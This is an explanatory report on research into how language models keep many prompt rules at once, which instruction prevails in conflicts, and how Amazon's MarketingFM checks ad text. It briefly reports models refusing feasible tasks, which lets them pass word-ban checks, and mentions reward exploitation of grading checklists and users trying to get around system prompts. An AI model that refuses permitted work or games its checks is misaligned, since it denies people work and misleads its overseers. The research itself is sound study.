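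Harada and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether responses kept all their rules. At five rules, the judge passed 81.5% of responses and the program checks passed 57.4%. At ten rules, the judge passed 65.7% and the program checks 21.3%, so the judge missed most of the decline. Code can check all of these rules, so a shop has no reason to use a judge for them. A shop may need a judge for rules about tone or claims, and that judge may similarly overstate how many advertisements keep every rule.

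*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tests whether rules fail independently of one another, using 36 types of rules and 15 models, including GPT-5.5. Averaged over the models, each added rule reduced the per-rule pass rate to about 92% of its previous level, from roughly 72% with one rule to 41% with eight. Failures of different rules were almost unrelated, with pairs averaging 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the two rules always fail together).

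The exceptions were mostly rules that depend on the same feature of a text, such as the number of sentences. Similarly, if a reply to Fernhill Audio's prompt is not valid JSON, a program can't find the headline or the body, so both length checks fail too.

GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, kept every rule in fewer than half of its responses once there were seven rules. Twelve of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer. How many rules a model can follow depends heavily on which rules they are. Eliav's models all kept ten rules in more than half of their essays, but Eliav's rules were easier than the 36 types in the 15-model test, which include puzzles such as a sentence that must correctly state its own word count.

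Compliance also fell about twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about words. Models avoided a forbidden word in 98% of responses when that was the only rule and in 90% on average across all prompts. Compliance with a rule requiring an exact number of paragraphs fell from 100% to 40%. Word bans may have held up better partly because a model that refuses the task also avoids the banned word, and so passes the check. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts on which they failed.

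### Hundreds of keywords

Some tests use far longer lists of rules and get better results because they measure something different. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. The score is the share of those words that appear in the report. With 500 words specified, the best of 20 models scored 68%.

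Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) describes a rerun with newer models, which included nearly all the required words when given 500. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, had to extend the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find the models' limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, despite a dip at 4,000. At the highest counts, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.

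Arize's conclusion that prompts can now be extremely detailed doesn't follow for a business that needs every rule kept, because a report with 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them. A model can also lengthen a report to fit another required word, whereas Eliav's essays had a length range and Fernhill Audio's body is limited to 90 characters. IFScale doesn't test prohibitions, formats or tone, as Arize partly acknowledges.

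Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that such tests measure a model's limits and the difficulty of the task together. All the rules apply to one text, so adding a rule also makes the text harder to write. Kutomanov therefore designed rules that can't interfere with each other. Under the rule "lake -> stone", for example, the model must replace every "lake" in a meaningless stream of nouns with "stone", and a program can determine the correct word at every position.

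GPT-4o mini made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, but with only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The model is small and old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. A 95% rate is also a low standard for publishing. If 37 rules each applied once and failures were independent, only 15% of responses would be free of errors.

Kutomanov hopes these units will eventually measure the load of an ordinary prompt, but there is not yet a way to convert a rule such as "keep the tone calm" into an equivalent number of word replacements.

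### Rules that conflict

Rules are not independent when keeping one makes another harder or impossible to keep. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) drew random stacks of 1 to 20 rules from a set of 22 and kept combinations that conflicted. They asked three models for advice under these rules and checked the replies with a program. The table gives the average pass rate per rule.

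| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 60.4% | 43.3% | 20.0% |

One reply by GPT-5-mini shows how such failures can spread. The prompt had eight rules, and the model obeyed the one that asked for valid JSON. It also mentioned a year, used the word "therefore" and stayed under 50 words. It broke the other four rules:

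- end with a separate line beginning "Summary:"
- include a Markdown heading for assumptions
- start with a title of at most ten words
- write everything in lowercase

Anand and Chattaraj say the choice of JSON made all four impossible, but their list of impossible pairs includes only the summary line and the heading. JSON can be entirely lowercase, although the lowercase rule does conflict with the capital S in "Summary:". The title check applies to the first line, which could have been a lone opening brace, but the model put all 29 words of its reply there.

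Of the 231 possible pairs of rules, 15 are logically impossible to follow together, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". Nine of the 15 involve JSON. These pairs account for part of the decline in the table. According to the researchers' list, any reply to a prompt with 20 of the 22 rules must break at least two of them, and usually four. The 20-rule results therefore exaggerate how often a model would break the rules in a sensible prompt.

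Other pairs are possible but still fail. To find them, Anand and Chattaraj compared how often a model kept both rules with the rate that independence predicts:

interaction = P(both kept) − P(first kept alone) × P(second kept alone)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed a rule to write exactly five bullet points and a rule to include an assumptions section when given each alone. It never followed both when given them together, so the interaction is 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. A reply with two assumptions and three other points would have satisfied both. The model also always followed a 50-word limit and a rule to include a "Reasoning" heading when given each alone, but it followed both only 40% of the time when given them together.

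The researchers estimate that about 12% of pairs conflict, but their reported confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, excludes that estimate. The individual pairs are therefore better evidence than the total. Conflicts can't explain all of the decline, because GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models and the steepest decline.

A shop can run a similar test before it adds a rule. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, IBM researchers Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave a model every pair of rules from a prompt, generated several responses to each pair, and counted the responses that broke at least one of the two rules. For Fernhill Audio's eight rules, that would mean testing 28 pairs. The researchers found that prompts with higher counts had lower pass rates. The count also rises when one rule is difficult on its own, so the formula above is better for detecting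 a conflict between rules.

Some conflicts can be found by reading the rules, without any test. Suppose Fernhill Audio adds the rule "Begin every reply with 'New:'". The first rule allows nothing outside the JSON object, so no reply can satisfy both. Changing the new rule to "Begin the headline with 'New:'" removes the conflict, but the word, the colon and the space after it take up five of the headline's 30 characters.

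### Rewriting the list once

Anand and Chattaraj tested whether a model could repair a list of rules before anyone used it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grouped the rules by type, merged those that overlapped, and stated which rule takes priority when two conflict. It then turned the rules into a numbered checklist with an instruction to verify every item before finishing. Rewriting takes one request per list, because a business can reuse the new version for every product.

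For stacks of 8 to 20 rules, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's per-rule pass rate by 11.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 1.2 points, which is within the range of chance. At 20 rules, the researchers also tested whether a new order or a longer prompt would have had the same effect:

| Version of the list | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
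| Original | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Rewritten | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |
| Only reordered by type | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |
| Only made longer | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |

The gain for GPT-5-mini clearly came from the rewriting, though the model still broke two thirds of its rules. In a smaller test with nine models, scores for the largest model from each of three providers changed by between −2.0 and +4.0 points. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that stronger models already work out how the rules fit together.

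The experiments did not compare the rewrite with a prompt written by a competent person. Randomly assembled sets of rules are also unusually disorganized, so a company whose rules are already compatible and sensibly ordered would probably gain less. A rewrite is still worth testing if the company uses a small, cheap model, but someone should read the new list first, since merging two rules can change what they mean.

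### Repairing and retrying

Elder and colleagues tried revising models' responses instead of their prompts, testing five open models with up to ten compatible rules. In the most successful method, the model wrote five revisions of its answer and a model judge chose the one that seemed to follow the most rules. With two rules, this raised the per-rule pass rate by up to 7 percentage points. With ten, the largest gain was 4 points, from 66% to 70% for Llama 3.3 70B.

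The judge's errors limited the method's results, since its verdicts were right only 73% of the time. Llama reached 75% when program checks replaced the judge in choosing among the revisions. Revising an existing answer also worked better than writing five new ones. Explaining each violation to the model slightly reduced the benefit. In the ten-rule test, 7 of 538 responses no longer answered the original question after the repair, so a shop should check that a repaired advertisement still describes the right product.

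*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports similarly limited gains. Asking a model to plan its answer first did not increase the number of rules it could handle. Asking it to check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, added one or two rules. Five attempts gave only about two fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts, because models tended to fail on the same prompts again. If an advertisement has failed three times, the shop should look for a conflict in the rules or the product details before paying for more attempts.

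Raising the output token limit helped some models more than planning did. It increased the number of rules DeepSeek V4 Pro could follow all at once in at least half of its responses from two to four. Reasoning uses tokens before the reply begins, so a low limit can make a model look worse at following rules than it is.

### Ordering and cutting rules

Studies disagree on how the order of rules affects compliance. MOSAIC found different position effects in different models. Elder and colleagues found no consistent effect, and *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports almost no relation between a rule's position and its pass rate. Kutomanov's review cites a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues in which models did better when the hardest rules came first. In IFScale, models neglected late rules most when the prompt had 150 to 200 rules, far more than most commercial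 prompts do.

Repeating rules may help more than moving them. Kutomanov also cites a 2026 study by Mittal in which repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. A shop could repeat its most important rule after the product details, which would add only a few tokens.

The evidence for shortening the list is stronger, because models followed each rule less often as the number of rules grew. Extra rules can also make models worse at the main task. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) varied the number of required keywords from 1 to 16 and reports that performance on mathematics problems dropped sharply at first as keywords were added. Making the prompt longer without adding rules had almost no effect. The study did not test advertisements, but a headline that must include four phrases has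 little room for anything else.

Splitting the work is another way to shorten a list of rules. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested prompts from real AI agents, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 rules. According to Kutomanov's summary, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the prompts. *AGENTIF* suggests dividing long instructions into smaller tasks, and Eliav recommends this from about 40 rules on but did not test it. Fernhill Audio could request the headline and the body separately, so that each request has only one length limit, but the two texts might then repeat each other.

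Removing one of eight rules that each hold 95% of the time raises the share of responses that follow every rule from 66% to 70%, even if the other seven hold no better. Good candidates for removal are rules that software can take over completely, such as a fixed closing line that code can add or a JSON format that constrained decoding can enforce.

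## Experiments on reworded rules, conflicting requests and long conversations

A rule that holds in a simple test can still fail when someone words it differently, when a user's request conflicts with it, or when many messages separate it from the reply, all of which happen in ordinary use.

### Ten versions of the same request

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested how 46 models cope with small changes to a request. They took the 541 IFEval prompts, on which the best models already scored above 95%, and had a language model write nine variants of each, three of every type:

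- **Rephrasing:** the same task and rules in different words.
- **Added rule:** an extra, compatible instruction, such as to separate paragraphs with one blank line. The scoring ignores it.
- **Changed rule or task:** "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words". If the rule has no adjustable part, as with JSON output, the task changes instead.

Dong and colleagues presented the study at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, in July 2026. Their measure, reliable@10, counts a test case as passed only if the model passes the original prompt and all nine variants.

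| Model | Original prompt | All ten versions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

Of the 46 models, GPT-5 had the smallest drop and Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, had the largest. These drops overstate the harm from rewording, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one even for a model unaffected by wording. If GPT-5 passed each version 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 66% of cases. It did better because its failures fell mostly in the same test cases.

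Only the rephrased variants test the effect of wording alone. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for variants with added rules and 88.7% for variants with changed rules or tasks. Most other models also scored highest on the rephrased variants.

Small changes to a number can matter too. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied the requested length from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many test cases fail, even though the new limit is looser.

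Ranking models by their scores on a single wording is also unreliable. Gemma 3 27B was 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th when all ten versions had to pass. Asking a model how confident it was of following a prompt didn't help, since its answers predicted success little better than chance. Generating several replies and having a program choose one worked much better. With three attempts per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B did with one.

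The rules in this study were in the user's message, whereas a shop uses the same rules for every product and only the product details vary. A shop should therefore test its prompt on a wide range of products, and retest it after even a minor edit.

### Whose instruction prevails

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates the ability to satisfy an instruction from the ability to decide which of two conflicting instructions prevails. It is one of several recent tests of the second ability. Suppose an employee at Fernhill Audio types "Write a 60-character headline for these headphones", but the system prompt allows only 30 characters. Under the instruction hierarchy, the model should keep to 30 characters and still write about the headphones, because the instructions conflict only on length.

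*IH-Challenge* (2026) credits the concept to Wallace and colleagues, who published it in 2024. OpenAI's Model Spec already put the developer's instructions above the user's that year. Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It tells Claude to treat a business's instructions roughly as an employee would treat those of a fairly trusted employer, and to follow unusual ones if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them. By default, users get somewhat less latitude than businesses. A business can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against their basic interests.

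Both companies clearly let a business set advertising rules such as a length limit or a banned word. Experiments are needed to find out how often the models follow such rules. Some users also deliberately try to get around a system prompt, which is a harder test than the ordinary conflicts described here.

### Control Illusion: two rules that can't both hold

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, first released in 2025 and published at the AAAI 2026 conference, gave models pairs of formatting rules that no reply could satisfy together. There were six kinds of conflict:

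- English or French
- all capitals or all lowercase
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least 10 sentences or fewer than 5
- including or avoiding certain keywords
- using a word at least five times or less than twice

The system prompt contained one rule, and the user's message contained the other, along with a task such as writing an email or an advertisement. The researchers also swapped the rules, so each had priority equally often. With 100 tasks, this made 1,200 combinations, each of which also had a longer, more detailed version. A program checked which rule the reply followed.

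The main measure is the share of replies that kept only the system prompt's rule. These are the results for the short versions:

| Model | One rule, no conflict | System rule kept in a conflict | Same, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
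| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

For the last column, the researchers added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt. This helped every model on the short prompts, but even GPT-4o broke the system rule in more than a third of replies.

Some replies satisfied neither rule, so Geng and colleagues also calculated a priority adherence ratio from the replies that kept exactly one:

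ratio = system rule kept / (system rule kept + user's rule kept)

A model that ignored the source of each rule would score 50%, because each rule appeared in both positions. GPT-4o mini scored 47.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.6% and Qwen-7B 14.4%. Claude and Qwen therefore favored the user's rule. That rule came last and was next to the task. Either may have contributed to this, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

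When two conflicting rules had equal rank in the user's message, all six models tended to choose lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and avoiding keywords over including them. The last tendency fits the earlier finding that models follow prohibitions over requirements when the two conflict. It suggests that, given a contrary request, models would be more likely to keep following a ban on "cheap" than a rule to include the shop's name.

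A shop can't count on the model to report a conflict, either. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12.0% of replies, and Qwen-7B in 0.1%. When GPT-4o mentioned it, it followed only the user's rule in 0.7% of those replies, but neither rule in about half.

### Bosses, experts and majorities

Geng and colleagues then tested whether a model responds more to social rank than to the system prompt's formal rank. They put both rules in one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, an article in the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a large majority of experts and a minority. The table shows how often three models chose the higher-ranking source, among replies that followed exactly one rule.

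| Model | System prompt over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The researchers conclude that social framing influences models more than the system and user roles do, perhaps because models learn about authority from ordinary text during their initial training. But the comparison is uneven because, in the social test, neither rule had the advantage of being in the last message beside the task, and the researchers also varied the order of the two rules. A score of 50% would again mean no effect, so the CEO had little influence on Qwen, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO. Only the majority of experts moved all three models in the expected direction.

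The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It hardly justifies adding "our CEO requires" to a prompt, although a shop could easily test the phrase.

### Conflicts in realistic prompts

Models did much better when the system prompt described a realistic assistant. For *SysBench* (2024), Qin, Zhang and colleagues collected 500 system prompts from online logs, had annotators refine them, and tested 16 models on requests that were compatible or in conflict with the prompts. GPT-4o kept every relevant rule in 77.8% of replies to compatible requests and 71.4% of replies to conflicting ones. The rate dropped much more for some weaker models, such as GLM-4-9B, which fell from 48.3% to 28.4%.

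GPT-4o's 71.4% is far above its average of 40.8% in *Control Illusion*. The two tests differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that realistic prompts make clear what the assistant is for, while those in *Control Illusion* give no reason for rules such as writing a blog post in capitals. A shop's prompt is more like the realistic ones, so *Control Illusion* probably overstates how often an ordinary request would override the shop's rules.

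RealGuardrails, the test by Mu and colleagues, includes subtler conflicts. It consists of 14 system prompts from real assistants and 239 handwritten user messages, some compatible with the rules and some not. In one message, a user asks a cold-email assistant to write to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, for help canceling an Apple TV subscription. This would be a cold email, but the system prompt covers only sales emails. GPT-4o explained this and offered to help with a sales email, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the message to Cook.

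GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the handwritten cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini passed 83.3%, but DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, passed only 46.9%. In about half of the cases, the researchers had added a list of banned words to the system prompt. These cases were considerably harder for both Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it that the researchers had trained to follow system prompts.

In another 504 cases, 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, came before the final request. The examples did more harm as separate exchanges than in a single message, and the harm increased with the number of examples. The situation is similar when an employee translates twenty emails in a chat and then asks for an advertisement.

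### The stress test with up to 20 rules

Mu and colleagues also added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required the model to output certain text under a certain condition. The researchers triggered the rules one by one with prepared messages and counted a run as a success only if the model handled every rule correctly. They ran the test 100 times for each number of rules.

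Success rates approached zero for all five models as rules were added, though o3-mini's was the last to fall that far. As with whole-response rates, the success rate can be near zero even when models follow most of the rules. If a model followed each of 20 rules 80% of the time, independently, about 1% of runs would succeed. The prompts contained no conflicts and no attempts to mislead the model, so the number of rules and the growing conversation were enough to cause the failures.

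### Training on preferred and rejected replies

To test whether training could help, Mu and colleagues collected another 1,850 system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, which both host user-made assistants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out the rules in each prompt, then wrote about five user messages that fit them and about five that conflicted with them. GPT-4o answered the resulting 18,497 messages.

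The researchers first fine-tuned models on these answers, mixed with other data. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. For 9,968 of the pairs, the preferred reply came from GPT-4o and the rejected one was the worst of three by Mistral 7B, a weaker model. These are the pass rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

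| Test | Before | After fine-tuning on answers | After preference training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases | 47.3% | 50.6% | 66.9% |
| Unrelated examples before the request | 61.9% | 29.2% | 81.0% |
| IFEval rules in the system prompt | 66.2% | 64.3% | 83.8% |

Training on good answers alone helped little and made the model much easier to distract. Most of the improvement came with the addition of rejected replies, and Mu and colleagues attribute this to the rules having clear right and wrong answers. The trained model scored above GPT-4o mini on all five of their system-prompt tests, although its lead on the handwritten cases was within the margin of error. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell slightly, from 68.0% to 66.0%.

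The handwritten test uses prompts from the same collections as the training data, so it favors this kind of training. The gain on the IFEval rules is better evidence that the skill carries over to other prompts.

Two methods that need no training helped less. When the untrained Llama model reviewed and edited its own replies, its score on the handwritten cases rose to 51.5%, but its score on some other tests fell. The other method compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt and strengthens the difference. It raised the score to 57.7% but requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

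### Five turns

SysBench also measured how long models keep following system-prompt rules in conversations of five user messages each. The table covers the conversations in which later messages build on earlier ones and shows how many were still free of violations after each reply.

| Model | Reply 1 | Replies 1–2 | Replies 1–3 | Replies 1–4 | Replies 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 68.5% | 53.1% | 43.3% | 33.7% |
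| Claude 3 Opus | 82.3% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.5% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

These figures can only fall, because one violation disqualifies a conversation permanently, so they don't show that the model got worse at the same pace. Across all 500 conversations, the published results imply that GPT-4o kept every relevant rule in about 83% of first replies and 75% of later ones. The decline is real but modest, and Qin and colleagues suggest it may be partly due to opening messages being simpler.

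According to the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), from the company that helped create SysBench, models generally followed rules about role and format better than rules about actions and style.

Earlier mistakes also affected later replies. When Qin and colleagues replaced a model's previous replies with correct ones, its later replies improved, especially in conversations where each message built on the last. It is therefore better to correct or delete an advertisement that breaks a rule than to leave it in the conversation when asking for the next one.

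### SEQUOR: fifty turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns. They extracted rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chats and removed those that models tend to follow without being told. Simulated users asked everyday questions while the rules stayed in force. A reply passed if it followed every rule that applied at that point.

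The table shows how far the pass rate fell from the first turn to the last, apparently in percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best of the 11 models.

| When the user set the rules | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

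The abstract gives smaller figures, just over 11% for a single rule and 40% for several, which appear to be the best model's results rather than the average.

The 63% fall has two causes: the number of rules rose from one to three, and the new rules were added during the conversation. Once all three were in force, models did worse than in conversations that had three rules from the start, so the timing had an effect of its own. If Fernhill Audio adds a rule, it should put the rule in the system prompt and start a new conversation instead of announcing it halfway through an old one.

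Some models may have failed because they no longer received the rule. When a conversation became too long for a model, the researchers dropped the oldest messages, which could include the one that set the rule. The pass rate still fell by 27% in the random condition, which largely avoids this problem because the rules in force were never more than 15 turns old. A system prompt that the shop's software sends with every request would not be dropped this way.

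The model judge was also strict, wrongly rejecting 11.5% of replies that kept a rule in a test with known answers. If that rate applied to each of three rules independently, even a perfect model would pass only about 69% of the time. A constant error like this makes the pass rates too low but doesn't explain why they fell over the conversation.

When a new rule replaced the old one, the average pass rate returned to its starting level, even at turn 41. Models could evidently still follow a rule late in a conversation if they had just received it, which is another reason to repeat important rules. The pass rate then fell again, often faster than it had after the first turn.

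All the rules in SEQUOR came from users, so the results don't directly measure how long a model keeps following a system prompt. For most advertising, a shop can avoid long conversations by sending each product as a separate request.

### Newer training and system-prompt scores

Developers now train models on conflicts between instructions. Each task in *IH-Challenge* has a high-priority instruction and a short program that checks whether the reply obeys it. During training, a second model writes a conflicting message and keeps revising it to find weak points in the model being trained. The simple tasks and program checks are meant to keep the model from learning shortcuts instead of which instruction takes precedence.

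Other researchers have changed what training rewards or how many ranks it covers. *HIPO* (2026) trains the model to be as useful as possible to the user, on the condition that it complies with the system prompt. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks. The platform's rules come first, then the business's system prompt, the settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data such as documents and tool results. A supplier's product description would belong to the last rank.

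In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked cases in which the system prompt sets one task and the user requests another, rather than the same task under different rules. Training two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, on such cases significantly improved how well they followed the instruction hierarchy in tasks they had not seen. Their average performance on tasks without conflicts hardly changed.

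*AdvancedIF* (2025), by He, Li and colleagues at Meta, is a demanding test of system prompts in long conversations. Human experts wrote the prompts and a checklist for each. The system-prompt part has 507 conversations, with an average of 11 turns and 9.8 checklist items. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the final reply, which passed only if it satisfied every item.

| Model | Final replies that passed, with full reasoning | With minimal reasoning |
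|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8% | 52.9% |

More reasoning made little difference here, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But more reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 81.3% to 86.9% in the part of the test with complex requests in a single user message.

GPT-5's 72.8% is better than it may look, because it corresponds to roughly 97% per item if each conversation has about ten independent items. The test is also harder than typical use, since the experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed. All four models now have successors, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

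He and colleagues also used checklists for training. One model wrote a checklist for each prompt, another judged the replies against it, and reinforcement learning rewarded replies that passed. Additional criteria discouraged replies that exploited the checklist. This raised the overall score of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, by 6.7 percentage points. A shop could test a prompt with the same kind of checklist, asking one yes-or-no question per rule about a sample of conversations that includes awkward requests from its own staff.

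## Measurements from advertising systems in use

Companies that generate large volumes of advertising text seldom publish a model's first reply directly. Programs and other models check it, the system rewrites or discards what fails, and people often read the rest. Most published figures therefore measure this whole process, and only a few show how well the model followed its prompt.

### Amazon's MarketingFM

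*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* describes MarketingFM, Amazon's system for writing search advertisements. For each search keyword, such as "wireless headphones for gym", it typically produces 12 headlines and 3 descriptions, in six steps:

1. The system looks up the products that Amazon's own search pages show for the keyword and adds their titles and descriptions to the prompt.
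2. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes texts from two prompts. One holds the marketing team's general requirements, and the other tells the model to start every headline with a call to action.
3. A second request to the model shortens the texts.
4. Code checks the wording. Headlines need an action phrase such as "Buy Now", and a stop list (a list of banned words) rules out "sale", "discounts" and "clearance".
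5. A model judge scores how relevant each headline is to the keyword, from 0 to 5, and the system replaces those that score below 4.
6. Human reviewers accept or reject each text.

Amazon added the third step because prompting alone had failed. Most headlines ran over the 30-character limit no matter how the team worded the prompt, and over half of the keywords were longer than 15 characters. Getting headlines that fit could take up to ten attempts. The team now has the model write twice as many headlines and descriptions as it needs. In a second request, the team tells the model that an earlier model did not follow all the requirements, repeats them, and asks for shorter versions. The paper calls this effective but does not give the share of headlines that fit afterwards.

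Amazon also wanted headlines to contain the search keyword, but it did not enforce this because many keywords were too long. Instead, it measured how often the keyword appeared.

### What 97% acceptance measures

Reviewers read 150,000 texts for 10,000 keywords and accepted 97.21% of them. These were their reasons for rejecting the others:

| Reason | Share of rejections | Share of all texts |
|---|---|---|
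| Not relevant to the keyword | 48.64% | 1.36% |
| Too specific | 22.49% | 0.63% |
| Exaggerated claim | 13.92% | 0.39% |
| Mention of a sale or discount | 7.11% | 0.20% |
| Bias | 5.96% | 0.17% |
| Too creative, or another reason | 1.88% | 0.05% |

"Bias" here means narrowing the audience without cause, such as offering "birthday gifts for kids" to someone who searched for "birthday gifts". About 300 texts mentioned a sale or discount, which Amazon's rules forbid. None of the reasons concerns length, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how many headlines kept to 30 characters.

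The share of texts that pass review also depends heavily on the product data. In an earlier test with 3,000 keywords, MarketingFM found products by comparing the meanings of keywords and product descriptions. It confused Stanley Cup ice hockey with Stanley drinking cups. Reviewers rejected 15% of the texts, including 10% for irrelevance and 7% for exaggerated claims (a text could have several faults). After Amazon switched to products from its own search pages, reviewers rejected 2.79%. The instructions and keywords also changed between the tests, so retrieval may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a shop that copied Amazon's prompts without the rest of the system could not expect 97% of its texts to pass.

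It is unclear how much filtering came before the review. About a quarter of the raw texts scored below 4 for relevance, and the paper describes replacing such headlines during generation. But Amazon later ran its automatic evaluator on the reviewed texts with the same threshold, and it still rejected about a third.

When Amazon rechecked a sample of the reviewers' decisions, 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were wrong. If these error rates held for all 150,000 texts, reviewers let through about 4,400 bad texts and correctly rejected about 3,000, so nearly 5% of the texts were bad, rather than 2.79%.

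The acceptance rate is also measured per text, and each keyword has 15 texts. If rejections were independent, reviewers would have accepted all 15 for about 65% of keywords. The true share is probably higher, because a misunderstood keyword tends to cause several of its texts to be rejected.

### More clicks, but not per view

Amazon tested the new advertisements against its older template-based ones on a major search engine. In the paper's detailed results, total clicks rose by 9% and views by 12% on desktop computers, while both rose by 8% on mobile devices. The click-through rate (clicks per view) did not change significantly on either, so the advertisements apparently gained clicks because the search engine showed them more often. The paper's abstract reports up to 9% higher click-through rates, but the 9% in the detailed results is the increase in total desktop clicks.

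The test did not measure whether the texts followed the rules. An advertisement that promised a forbidden discount might attract more clicks than one that complied.

### Automatic reviewers

Amazon also built an evaluator to reduce the cost of human review. It combines the stop list and other program checks with a model judge, which scores a text's relevance and whether it is too narrow for the keyword. The evaluator agreed with the human reviewers on 89.57% of the 150,000 texts:

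| | Evaluator accepted | Evaluator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | 88.31% | 8.90% |
| Reviewers rejected | 1.53% | 1.26% |

The evaluator caught 45% of the texts that human reviewers rejected, and only about one in eight of its rejections matched a human one. That share is over four times what rejecting texts at random would achieve, so the evaluator has some value as a filter, but it can't replace the reviewers. Amazon's researchers call its agreement with the reviewers substantial alignment, but overall agreement is a less useful measure because a program that accepted every text would have agreed with the reviewers 97.21% of the time.

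With stricter thresholds, the evaluator caught 65% of the texts that people had rejected, but it also rejected acceptable texts that made up 35% of the total. That might be a reasonable trade for a company that can generate replacements cheaply, since Amazon says automatic evaluation costs 1/200 as much as human review.

Agreement was lower on test samples with many more rejected texts. It was 68% with the original judge prompt, and between 67% and 73% after a stronger model proposed revisions. Agreement fell to 52% when that model also set the acceptance thresholds, compared with 67% to 71% when experts set them.

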